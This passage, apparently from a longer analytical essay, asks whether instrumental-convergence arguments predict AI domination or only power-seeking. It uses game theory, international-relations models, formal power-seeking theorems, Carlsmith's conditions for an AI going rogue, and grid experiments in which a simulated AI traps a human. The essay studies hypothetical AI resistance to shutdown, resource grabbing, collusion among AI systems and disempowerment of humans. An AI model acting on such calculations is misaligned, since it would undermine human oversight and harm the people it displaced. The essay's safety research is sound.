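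### When a partner's gain is a threat

Fearon's argument bears on a dispute among scholars of international relations about relative gains. Joseph Grieco, a realist, argued in 1988 that a state may reject a profitable deal because its partner would profit more. He wrote the state's utility as:

U = V − k(W − V)

In Grieco's model, a state's utility from a deal is its own gain minus k times the gap between its partner's gain and its own, where k is how much the state cares about that gap. If a deal brings state A a gain of 3 and state B a gain of 5, A's utility is 3 − 2k, so A refuses the deal if k is above 1.5. Grieco expected k to be higher between enemies than between allies.

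This plays a similar role to the exponent in Poulshock's utility function and has the same weakness, since it assumes the concern it is supposed to explain. In 1991, Robert Powell showed that states could behave this way even if they cared only about absolute gains. In his model, cooperation breaks down when a state could use a relative gain to attack its partner with acceptable losses, but the states can cooperate if war would be too destructive.

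We can see this by combining Powell's idea with the ratio form of the contest success function. Suppose A and B hold 100 each, and a deal would raise A to 110 and B to 140. In a war, each side's strength equals its total holdings, m is 2, and the winner takes whatever survives. After the deal, B would have a 62% chance of winning.

If war destroyed 20% of everything, B could expect about 124 from fighting, which is less than the 140 it already has, so A can safely accept the deal. If war destroyed only 5%, B could expect 147 and would attack, leaving A with an expected 91. A would do better to refuse the deal and keep its 100, since neither side would gain from attacking while they were equal. With these numbers, the deal is safe for A only if war would destroy more than about 9%.

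A leader that is far ahead can let others grow with less risk to itself, though they may still have reason to fear it. If A held 300 and B held 30, a deal that raised them to 310 and 60 would give B less than a 4% chance of winning a war. B would have more to fear from A, which would gain by attacking after the deal if war destroyed less than about 13% of their combined holdings.

Also in 1991, Duncan Snidal argued that concern for relative gains matters much less when there are many states. If A cares only about how it compares with the average of the other states, it refuses the deal that brings A 3 and B 5 when B is the only other state, because B gains more. If there is also a third state that gains nothing, the others gain 2.5 on average, so A accepts. A also has a reason to accept because B could otherwise make the same deal with another state. But Snidal's argument is weaker if two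 states are much stronger than the rest, because each then compares itself mainly with the other.

### Leaders who pay for growth

A leader may also expand the system at its own expense. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the Great Depression was so deep and long because no country was both able and willing to stabilise the world economy by keeping its market open to other countries' goods and lending to them in a crisis. Britain was no longer able to do this, and the United States was unwilling.

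A member with a large enough stake in the system can gain by paying for a public good even if nobody else contributes, as with Olson's encompassing interest. Suppose the good costs 10 and brings benefits worth 30, which the members receive in proportion to their size. A leader with half of the system gets 15 and would pay for the good alone, as would any member with more than a third. A member with a tenth gets 3 and would rather wait for somebody else to pay.

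The leader gains 5 after paying, while the others gain a total of 15 without paying. If they use the extra income to grow faster, the leader's share may fall below a third, and the leader will then stop paying unless the others agree to contribute. The leader may also refuse to pay from the start if it cares mostly about relative power, or if another member that benefits could become a dangerous rival. The argument is strongest when the leader is large and secure and the benefits it provides are spread over many small members.

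The leader can also make the good less public, for instance by opening its market only to countries that obey it. This both expands the system and gives the leader power over its members.

### Growing the pie when values differ

A related argument, often called "growing the pie", is that people and groups with different values can all have more of what they value if they use their resources to enlarge the total. When each tries to increase its own share instead, much of the effort cancels out.

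Imagine ten groups of equal size. Each can spend one unit on a shared project that adds 3 to the total, of which every group gets 0.3, or on a campaign that takes 1.5 from the others. Each group gains a net 2 if all ten choose the project and loses 1 if all ten campaign. But a group's own choice gains it 0.5 if it campaigns and loses it 0.7 if it contributes, so this is another prisoner's dilemma. As with public goods, a large enough group, such as one with 60% of the total, would choose the project even if no other group did.

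Christiano (2013), in *Against moral advocacy*, argued that trying to change society's long-term values is unlikely to be a reasonable goal. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering had encouraged people to spread their own values. Its author, partly persuaded by Christiano, added a note withdrawing that advice where it encourages people to defect in prisoner's dilemmas. The author reasoned that promoting one's own values to others' detriment wastes resources that could go to projects that benefit everyone, but still defended using argument to help people discover what they care about.

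*Moral Trade* (2015) describes how people with conflicting moral views can also trade to reach an outcome that is better by each person's standards. For instance, someone who cares most about animals might donate to the poor if someone who cares most about the poor gives up meat in return.

Supporters offer further reasons to prefer a larger total. People are more likely to help with a project they also value, and someone who may be wrong about what is valuable has less reason to want all the power. Some add that when people reason alike, each should treat their choice as a sign of what the others will choose. None of these reasons requires a group to let others take what it has. A group that always contributes while its rivals campaign will shrink, and its values will lose influence.

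The argument also holds only if everyone wants to enlarge the same total. *Convergence and Compromise* notes that people with very different worldviews agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but says this doesn't show that humanity will come to share the same values. People may agree to create wealth and then fight over what to do with it. If they expect such a fight, relative power matters again, and they face the same commitment problem as rival states.

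### Conditions that favour opening or closing

The table assumes that everything else stays the same.

| Condition | Leader's tendency | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The leader competes with other members for the same customers | Close | A link removes its advantage, and more so the larger its lead |
| The leader can tax or charge for what others produce | Open | It shares in their growth |
| The leader is moderately ahead, and growth would weaken its hold | Close | It is safe only if nothing changes |
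| The leader's position would survive the growth | Open | It can take the gain without fear of replacement |
| Members can easily replace a leader that blocks growth | Open | Blocking would cost it its position |
| An outside power threatens the whole system | Open | Growth helps the system defend itself |
| One rival could turn its gains into force at little cost | Close | The rival may attack later |
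| Gains spread over many small members | Open | No single member becomes a threat |
| Nobody can enforce promises made before power shifts | Close | A stronger rival need not compensate the leader |
| The leader receives a large share of the benefits of public goods | Open | It gains even if it pays for them alone |

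## Does the instrumental argument predict domination, or only a search for power?

Whether a leader opens or closes a network depends on how it earns its income and who might replace it. The instrumental argument tries to predict what a capable agent will do without any such information, and without knowing the agent's goals. It has three premises:

1. Power would help an agent reach almost any goal.
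2. Capable agents pursue what helps them reach their goals.
3. The power they pursue includes power over humans.

Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence contains the first two, joined by the word "implying". Domination comes in only with the third.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses these ideas in a longer argument about the period up to 2070. The first three premises are that it will become possible to build powerful AI agents, that people will have strong incentives to do so, and that safe agents will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use. The other three are that some of the unsafe agents will seek power over humans, that this will disempower humanity, and that the disempowerment will be a catastrophe. Thorstad points out that the instrumental premises are supposed to explain both why safe agents are hard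 to build and why unsafe ones would seek power.

### Counting an agent's options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their agent moves between a fixed set of states, and its goal is a list of rewards, one for each state. POWER, in capitals, is how well the agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals:

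POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s onwards, with later rewards weighted by the discount factor γ. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer change. The fraction in front turns the total into a reward per step.

In the paper's main example, an agent can go left, go right or shut down, and it can't reverse any of these choices. The right side has two states, and the agent can stay in either one or move between them. The left side also has two states, but the agent can stay in only one of them. Suppose we draw each state's reward at random between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent gets whatever reward that state has, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one draw. On the right, the agent can pick the better of two states, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. The state on the left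 where it can stay has a POWER of about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

Some goals still favour going left. Turner and colleagues prove that these goals are never in the majority, because everything the agent can do on the left has a match on the right. If a goal favours the left, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces a goal that favours the right. The proof relies on a symmetry condition, which requires one set of options to contain a copy of the other once we relabel the states.

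Suppose an agent can end up permanently in one of three places, a shutdown state or either of two rooms, and we assign them rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of the six possible assignments, and one of the rooms gets it in the other four. With 99 rooms, shutdown would get the highest reward in only 1% of assignments. For this reason, Turner and colleagues conclude that very patient agents tend to avoid being switched off. In Pac-Man, they tend to avoid the ghosts under most reward functions, even though few of those functions resemble the game's real score.

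The theorems support the first premise and assume the second, since an optimal agent always does what best serves its goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned behaviour is rarely optimal in complex environments. A chapter of *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to learned behaviour.

Turner and colleagues prove nothing about the third premise. They conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but add that nobody yet formally understands when, or whether, seeking POWER disempowers others. In their model, a fixed rule determines what follows from each action in each state, and other people can appear only as part of that rule, much like the weather. The model therefore gives them no POWER of their own to lose. Studying that loss would require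 a model that measures POWER for several agents at once.

Seeking POWER can mean leaving things intact. Turner and colleagues suggest that an optimal robot crossing a room with a vase in it would tend not to break the vase straight away, because that would reduce the robot's options. An agent could leave a trade partner intact for the same reason.

### When an agent takes from a region

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) comes closer to the third premise, because its model includes places where people might live. The model is a universe divided into regions. The agent has a pool of resources, uses some in each region, and may get others back. It values each region's final state and adds these values up. It is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's possible states equally.

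Benson-Tilsen and Soares use "cheap lunch" for a series of actions that returns at least the resources it uses. Solar panels are an example, because they take energy to build but later return more. Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region, can get a cheap lunch there, and could use the resources to do better elsewhere than it could without them. Then every optimal plan includes getting resources from that region.

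An agent that cares a little about a region can still do better by taking its resources than by leaving it alone. If those resources would raise the value of what the agent achieves elsewhere from 100 to 130, leaving the region alone can be optimal only if the agent values the region's best state at least 30 more than its worst.

They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently ruins that bit, or use one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in its home region, which starts with four 0s, and is indifferent to a neighbouring region that also has four bits. If it uses only its own bits, it can burn two to flip the other two, and ends with two 1s. If it burns all four of the neighbouring bits, it can flip all four of its own, and ends with four 1s.

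An agent that did care about the neighbouring region would rearrange it. If the agent liked 1s everywhere, for example, it would change or burn nearly every 0 there, whatever pattern the inhabitants preferred. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that people would be badly off in either case unless the agent's values matched theirs.

This example leaves no room for expansion, though, because flipping a bit never creates a new one and burning a bit destroys it. The general model does allow production, but its theorems don't specify how the agent gets its resources. They show only that it will do something in the region that brings in new ones, which could be buying ore or stealing it.

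Whether an agent trades with others or takes their resources depends on which gains it more. Waser and Hall, two earlier writers on AI, argued that trade and cooperation are useful for most goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that this is reasonable only if the machine isn't much more powerful than all of humanity. An agent that could gain far more by rearranging the region than by trading with its inhabitants would rearrange it.

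They also reject the idea that a powerful agent would ignore Earth because so much energy is available elsewhere. Every square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds roughly ten times that much energy in plants and other living matter. An agent could collect this as well as whatever it finds in space. But their theorem applies only if the agent can do so using resources that the rest of its plan leaves free. If every machine it could send to Earth would gather more in the asteroid belt, the theorem doesn't apply.

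The model also makes taking look safer than it might be. What happens in a region depends only on that region's state and what the agent does there. People the agent robs can fight back at home, but they can't warn the next region, and the next region won't arm itself or refuse to trade. This excludes the pressure from neighbours that made skimming better than stealing in Thompson's second situation. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the model can handle other agents only if we assume the agent has general methods for predicting the results of its actions.

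### More options in every direction

Tarsney asks what we can say about power without assuming regions, rewards over time or anything else specific about the agent's situation. He describes a position by the "lotteries" it offers, meaning all the ways the agent could spread probability over possible outcomes. He then considers an agent whose goals are chosen at random, with no outcome more likely than another to be the one it wants.

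In his simplest definition, inclusion, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. Suppose an agent that does nothing has a one-third chance of each of three outcomes. A new position would also let it raise the chance of the first outcome to 60%, with 20% for each of the others. Agents that value the first outcome above the average of the other two would prefer the new position, and the rest would be indifferent. If we draw each utility uniformly between 0 and 1, half of agents strictly prefer the new position. The other half decide by coin toss, so 75% choose it overall.

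His stronger definition, interiority, requires the new position to extend the agent's options in every direction. In the example, the agent would be able to raise the probability of any of the three outcomes to 60%. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others would gain from this, so it is certain to choose the new position and would even accept some risk of a bad outcome to get there. Money, energy and computing power come close to meeting this definition, to the extent that they help with any goal.

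Tarsney proves the first premise for power in these two senses. But he grants that real choices rarely fit them, because almost every option rules out something that another would have allowed. He therefore tries looser versions that compare only how wide a range of outcomes an agent can bring about, not which ones. These rank more positions, but he proves that no such ranking can compare every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

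His proof compares the power to avoid an outcome with the power to achieve one. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one of them and has an equal chance of each of the other three. In position B, it can raise the chance of any one to 50%, which leaves about 17% for each of the others.

| Agent | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
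| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An agent that can accept every outcome but one prefers A, because A gives it the power to prevent that outcome. An agent that values only one outcome prefers B, which gives it the power to bring that outcome about. We can't rank the two positions unless we know which kind of agent is more likely.

### Which is more power, expansion or domination?

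Tarsney doesn't apply this result to the choice between expanding and dominating, but it seems to carry over, judging by his definitions. In the invented example from the beginning, expansion left the agent with 24 and the others with 126, while domination left the agent with 21 and the others with 49.

Suppose the agent wants a telescope that costs 23, and nobody objects. It can buy one after expansion but not after domination. If it instead wants something that everyone else would use all their resources to oppose, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total, it succeeds 16% of the time after expansion and 30% of the time after domination. Each route offers something that the other doesn't, so neither counts as more power by inclusion or by interiority. His looser definitions might rank some pairs like this, but not all.

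Whether others object therefore matters a great deal. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they would defer to anyone who suggested a different topping. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and the others' power doesn't reduce it. He thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves open when disempowering others would be useful for most goals.

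The prediction of domination is better supported for an agent close to total control. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could also choose one in which everyone trades freely and the system grows. Its options would include all of the expander's options, so Tarsney's theorem applies again. Near-total control is almost as attractive as total control, and most agents would make a large sacrifice or take a large risk to get it if they could otherwise achieve very little.

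How large a risk an agent should take to gain control depends on what it can expect if it doesn't try. Suppose control is worth 1 to the agent and a failed attempt is worth 0. If not trying is worth 0.2, the agent should try whenever its chance of success is above 20%. If not trying is worth 0.9, that chance must be above 90%.

### Objections from Gallow and Thorstad

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow tested the thesis with similar tools in *Instrumental Divergence* and found that agents with random desires do share some tendencies, including favouring choices that leave less to chance and keeping their desires as they are. The first tendency could count for or against domination. An agent that ruled everyone would face fewer surprises, but trying to gain that power might leave more to chance than any other choice.

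According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that agents may prefer to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering humans might remove some options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. This weakens the claim that an agent with total control could do everything an expander could. If the possible outcomes include other people freely choosing to cooperate, force cannot bring that about.

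Tarsney quotes another objection from Gallow, that it is easy to define power so that it is bound to be useful, which makes the claim that power is useful true but uninteresting. Tarsney answers that agents may give something up or take a risk to gain power in his sense, and that this claim isn't trivial. His results also cover survival and free information, two other goals that people have proposed as useful for almost anything.

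Thorstad's main objection, which he illustrated with the bank robbery, concerns the step from the first premise to the second. In the regional model, the other goals that hold an agent back would appear as a preference about the state of the region where people live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares allow for such a preference, but their theorem no longer applies if the preference is strong enough. The mathematics therefore doesn't answer Thorstad's objection. We can use it to work out how much an agent would have to care about others before it left them alone, but not how much it does care.

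Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a country can seek power without destroying all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about their people.

Thorstad also has three objections to using Turner's theorem as an argument for catastrophe. One is that the theorem is mainly about avoiding shutdown. That would help explain why we couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity, but it gives no reason to think it would try.

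His next objection is that the result depends on how we count states. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things like counting sheep. Suppose Dreamland has 200 states in the example with 99 rooms. If we assign rewards at random, the best state will be in Dreamland about 67% of the time, so for most goals the agent now does best by going there. Either we could make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike. If the agent would see this, we can't learn much about shutdown by counting states either.

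The same problem arises if we use counting to compare expansion with domination. Suppose expansion leads to three possible futures and domination to two. A random goal then favours expansion 60% of the time. If we instead describe each domination future as five slightly different ones, 77% of goals favour domination, although the world has not changed.

Finally, Thorstad argues that we learn little about how real agents behave by swapping their rewards. In his example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of swaps that favour crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. He thinks the same could be true of an AI agent that learned its values from reasonably good training.

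### How strong are the replies?

One reply to Dreamland is that people give AI agents goals in the outside world, which counting sheep doesn't advance. This seems right, and such goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources, without our having to count states. But the reply adds an assumption about the agent's goals. Thorstad takes Gallow to have shown that the instrumental argument can't establish problematic power-seeking without more assumptions of this kind.

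On the objection about swapped values, Turner and colleagues already accept that some goals are more likely than others because designers try to choose good rewards. Their concern is that it may be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney adds that precise odds matter less when the stakes are this high, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be worrying. He also considers agents that intrinsically dislike seeking power, and argues that if we know nothing about an agent's values, it is no more likely to dislike power than to be drawn to it. However, we do know something about the values of AI systems that people deliberately train.

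The dispute is then about what training produces. Thorstad accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree, but misalignment can be as minor as caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or so much about something else that it outweighed everything. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that was told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gave every living person tumours to test drugs. Thorstad put a version of this to GPT-4o, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise the right response, which answers the worry that an AI would take its instructions too literally. It is much weaker evidence of what an agent would do with a real opportunity and something to gain.

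### Carlsmith's conditions

In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith accepts that discussions of instrumental convergence, including some of his own earlier work, were too vague about when seeking power is worthwhile overall. He sets out three groups of conditions for an AI to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in harmful and unintended ways.

The first group concerns agency. The AI must be able to make plans, act on them, and stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. It must also consider a plan that involves going rogue. As for its motives, it must care about outcomes in the world, and over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to use stolen computers. Carlsmith expects companies to build AI agents that meet most of these conditions, because they want agents that can run long, complicated projects.

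He is much less sure about the third group, the incentives. Going rogue has to be better, by the AI's own standards, than its best alternative. Carlsmith names four things that matter here: how good the alternative is ("satisfaction"), how much the AI wants the power ("ambition"), how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it ("inhibition"), and how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt ("failure aversion"). We can write this as a simple condition, where p is the chance of success:

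p × (value of power − inhibition) + (1 − p) × value of failure > satisfaction

The next table uses made-up numbers, with the power itself worth 100.

| Satisfaction | Inhibition | Value of failure | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 0 | 75% |
| 70 | 20 | 0 | 88% |
| 60 | 20 | −100 | 89% |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 60% |

If satisfaction were 85 and inhibition 20, going rogue wouldn't be worth it for the AI even if it were certain to succeed. So people can make an AI less likely to go rogue by changing either its motives or its options. Carlsmith compares this to crime, which societies prevent both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. An AI could expand a shared system instead of going rogue, and the more it gains that way, the better its chance of taking over must be before it tries.

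The condition is less demanding if the AI can take over very easily and in many ways. Failure is then so unlikely that it hardly matters. Inhibitions matter less too, because the AI can probably find a route it doesn't mind taking. It therefore needs to prefer control only slightly to its best alternative. With these numbers, it would take over even if satisfaction were 99. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI risk gets much of its force from assuming this kind of overwhelming advantage, and is much harder to make without it.

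He finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would have such an advantage if AI progress were very fast, but he doesn't think this is certain. Slightly weaker AI systems would already exist, and people could have used them to improve security and to watch the new agent. Rival projects might also be close behind.

### From power to domination

The instrumental argument gives a good reason to expect agents with long-term goals to value survival, resources and keeping their options open. It predicts domination only with several further assumptions. The agent must want something that other people would resist, or need things that they hold and won't sell at a price it will accept. It must also expect to gain more by taking than through the best arrangement that doesn't displace others, after subtracting what it would lose by fighting and what the fight would destroy.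 Its concern for other people must be too weak to outweigh the difference.

An agent with an overwhelming advantage loses little by fighting, so even a small conflict of aims could be enough for it to dominate others. Whether a less powerful agent does so depends on conditions that the economic models describe, such as whether people can leave, how much a fight destroys, and whether the agent shares in what others produce. Greater capability can therefore make domination more likely even if an agent's goals stay the same, because winning becomes easier.

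Carlsmith warns that several AI systems could take control together even if none of them could do it alone. He thinks this will be harder to prevent than a takeover by a single system, because people would probably rely on some of those same systems to keep the others in check. Copies of one model may work together because they share goals. Systems with different goals would have to make a deal, and each would need some reason to believe that the others would keep it once humans had lost control.

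## What changes when power is measured for several agents at once?

In the theorems of Turner and colleagues, only one agent has any POWER. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extended the measure to games with several players, in a project that Turner supervised. A player's POWER is what it could expect to get by responding as well as possible to the way the others play, averaged over the goals it might have:

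POWER of a player = average over its goals of (its best expected reward, given the others' strategies)

Stavrianos's example is a team working on a project. A member's POWER over the result is highest if the others do whatever that member asks, and lowest if they sabotage the work. Usually the others have their own aims, and the member's POWER falls in between.

Turner first considered defining power as what a player could enforce against everyone else's best efforts, which would have treated the other players as enemies whatever they wanted. The final definition takes their strategies as given, so it leaves out the ability to change them. Turner mentions the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel can bully the other into swerving. POWER captures the advantage of facing someone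 who will swerve, but it leaves out the ability to make them swerve, and that ability is a clear case of "power over".

### When the total is fixed

Stavrianos proves that if the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c, their POWER adds up to at least c. The sum equals c if and only if the players are in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only its own strategy, whichever of its possible goals it has.

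We can check this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin. A gets 1 if the sides match and B gets 1 if they differ, so the total is always 1. Suppose A shows heads 70% of the time and B shows heads 60% of the time. A could win 60% of the time by always showing heads, and B could win 70% of the time by always showing tails. Their POWER values are therefore 0.6 and 0.7, which add up to 1.3. If both show heads half the time, each has a POWER of 0.5.

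The extra 0.3 comes from missed opportunities. With the strategies they actually use, A wins 54% of the time and B wins 46%, so A falls short of its best response by 0.06 and B by 0.24. The same accounting works in any game:

total POWER = total reward + what the players miss by not giving their best responses

Stavrianos concludes that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities available to them. This is true once every agent plays well, but total POWER can rise while they are still improving.

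| A shows heads | B shows heads | A's POWER | B's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 70% | Never | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If B becomes less predictable, as in the second row, A loses POWER. If B instead notices A's habit and always shows tails, B wins 70% of the time, its best result against A's current strategy. But A could now win every time by showing tails too, so A's POWER rises to 1. So an agent that gets better at exploiting others may also become easier to exploit.

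In the comments on the post, one reader was underwhelmed because it seemed obvious that if one player gets better at a constant-sum game, the others have less room to get what they want. Turner replied that instrumental convergence had also seemed obvious before anyone proved anything about it. He had expected total POWER to stay constant however people played, and the theorem showed he was wrong.

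Another reader disliked the idea that players have more POWER in total when they all play badly, and suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner thought this would be misleading, and I agree. In a chess game between two beginners, either could win easily by playing perfectly, although only one can win. A measure of what each player could do should count both possibilities.

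### When the total can grow

A more serious limit is that the theorem assumes a fixed total reward, so better play can only remove missed opportunities. If the players could also produce more together, better play might increase total POWER.

The stag hunt is a simple example. Two hunters each choose between hunting a stag and hunting hares. If both hunt the stag, they catch it and each gets a payoff of 5. A hunter who goes after hares gets 2 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing.

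| How they hunt | POWER of each hunter | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Both always hunt hares | 2 | 4 |
| Each hunts the stag half of the time | 2.5 | 5 |
| Both always hunt the stag | 5 | 10 |

In the stag hunt, always hunting hares and always hunting the stag are both Nash equilibria. If the hunters start by mixing the two and then learn their best responses, their total POWER could fall from 5 to 4 or rise to 10, depending on whether each can count on the other. An opponent can exploit a predictable player in matching pennies, but a hunter who reliably goes after the stag doubles the other's POWER and loses nothing, as long as the other joins in.

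Stavrianos also suspects that players with identical goals each have as much POWER as possible. This would need a further condition, because even if the hunters shared their catch equally, and so always got the same reward, hunting hares would still be an equilibrium, and each hunter's POWER there would be only 2.

A reader asked whether power is also scarce in games that aren't constant-sum. The reply was that this was a conjecture, proved only for the constant-sum case. The reader then pointed out that a game usually starts with a fixed list of moves, whereas in real life a new idea can create new options. Creating options is one of the main ways to expand a shared system, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

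### A human and an AI on a grid

Most agents have goals that are neither identical nor directly opposed. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) had a simulated human and a simulated AI with unrelated goals move around a small grid, and examined whether the positions that gave one agent more POWER gave the other less.

Harris and Suo drew a random reward between 0 and 1 for each agent in every state, and repeated this many times to represent many possible goals. The human learned first, while the AI moved at random. Harris and Suo then froze the human's strategy and let the AI learn the best response to it. This represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their strategy is effectively fixed. They calculated each agent's POWER in every state, using a formula like the one for a single agent, and measured the correlation between the two agents' POWER across states.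 A correlation of −1 would mean that the AI's POWER fell linearly as the human's rose.

On an open three-by-three grid, the correlation between the agents' power was about −0.5 when their goals were unrelated and 1 when their goals were identical. It reached zero only when the correlation between their rewards was about 0.2. So on this grid, the AI had to partly share the human's goals just to avoid a conflict over positions.

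The larger experiment used a maze with 31 open cells on a seven-by-seven grid. Two agents can occupy 961 pairs of positions, or 930 if they can't share a cell. Harris and Suo compared short-sighted agents (discount factor 0.1) with far-sighted ones (discount factor 0.99).

| Agents in the maze | Can share a cell | Can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

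The correlation was negative in every case, so the conflict wasn't limited to the tiny grid. These results don't isolate the effect of the grid's size, because the maze also has walls and dead ends.

Short-sighted agents who could block each other both lost POWER when they stood side by side, so they had a shared interest in keeping apart. In this maze, however, a far-sighted AI could gain POWER by blocking the human. Its POWER was highest when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was two steps from being able to shut it in. The human's POWER in those positions was much lower. Harris and Suo noticed that this advantage from domination appeared quite abruptly once the discount factor was somewhere above 0.9.

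Harris describes the series' results as direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence. But the agents' goals are less separate than "unrelated" suggests, because each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions. When the AI moves, the human faces a completely new set of rewards, even if the AI isn't in the way.

The correlation depends on this assumption. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position and the two could share a cell, neither would affect the other, and the correlation across all 961 pairs of positions would be exactly zero. So the experiment shows that agents with unrelated goals can conflict when each cares about something the other influences, but not how often that happens outside the grid.

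The human is also unusually helpless because it never adapts to the AI. It can't, for example, learn to avoid the corridor or offer the AI anything. The AI has learned the best response to the human's fixed strategy, which is an extreme case of skill at predicting others. When the two can share a cell, the AI's POWER hardly depends on where the human is.

A correlation also doesn't measure how much POWER an agent gains or loses. In one comparison between short-sighted agents, the human's POWER was only about 4% lower when the AI was at a junction, where it had more options, than when it was in a corridor (0.653 versus 0.680).

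The agents could not enlarge their world, because the number of cells was fixed and neither agent could build anything, open a wall or bring in a new member. Their rewards weren't constant-sum, since some pairs of positions were good for both, but they could only move between existing states. The experiment therefore tests whether agents get in each other's way in a fixed space, and does not test expansion.

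Harris and Suo present their results only as examples of what can happen, taken from a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran, and add that real rewards tend to be sparser than the ones they used. Turner later added a broader warning to Stavrianos's post. He considers it a mistake to treat reward functions as goals, because the rewards used in training change an AI system without necessarily becoming its goals. The same warning applies to the grid experiments, which show what agents with certain goals would value, but not which goals training would produce.

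### Making human power the goal

An AI that shares one person's goals could still harm others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies an AI assistant that helps a user in an environment where a bystander can also act. It counts the bystander as disempowered if they end up with less influence over what happens than they would have had with a reference assistant. The assistant can disempower the bystander even in a very simple setting, although the simulated people, like the human in the maze, don't adapt to losing power.

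Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed giving an AI the objective of increasing the power of people in general. They derived a revised version from a list of axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). The AI doesn't try to find out what anyone actually wants. It considers a wide range of goals that a person might have and estimates the person's chance of achieving each one, counting later success for less. The estimate allows for human mistakes, habits and social norms. It then calculates:

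individual power = log₂ of the sum of (chance of achieving each goal)²

Power is measured in bits. A person who can choose any of eight outcomes with certainty has 3 bits of power, since 2³ is 8. Squaring each outcome's probability gives reliable options more weight. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has 0 bits. This is because 4 × (1/2)² is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

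To combine the power of different people, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives most weight to those who have least:

group power = −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−ξ × individual power)

The parameter ξ, which is 1 in the 2025 version, sets how strongly the AI should avoid inequality. With that setting, two people with 3 bits of power each have a group power of 2. If the AI moved 2 bits from one to the other, leaving them with 1 and 5, group power would fall to about 0.9.

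With ξ at 1, the AI can't justify taking away one person's last choice between two options (1 bit of power) by giving more power to one other person who also has 1 bit, however large the gain. But large enough gains for two other people can justify it. If three people have 1 bit each, reducing one to zero and raising the other two to 3 bits increases group power. Under the general condition in the 2026 version, ξ must be about 10 to protect one person against any gains to a thousand others who start with 1 bit each, and about 33 for eight billion others. The protection of individuals, which is much of the appeal of this approach, therefore depends on the value someone chooses for ξ.

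The AI adds up group power over time in a similar way. It discounts the distant future and gives extra weight to periods when people have little power. Without discounting, and with the parameter for inequality over time set to 1, the AI prefers two periods with a group power of 2 each to one period at 0 followed by one at 10. Another parameter makes it avoid uncertain futures.

Heitzig and Potham want the AI to choose higher-scoring actions more often, but not always the highest-scoring one, because the formula will almost certainly miss some aspects of power.

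### What such an AI would do

One result of the small models that Heitzig and Potham analyse mathematically is that the AI should not offer people too many options. If a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular wrong one, five options give them 1.8 bits of power and 19 give them 2.4. A hundred options give them only 1.5, because they make so many mistakes. The AI would therefore offer about 19.

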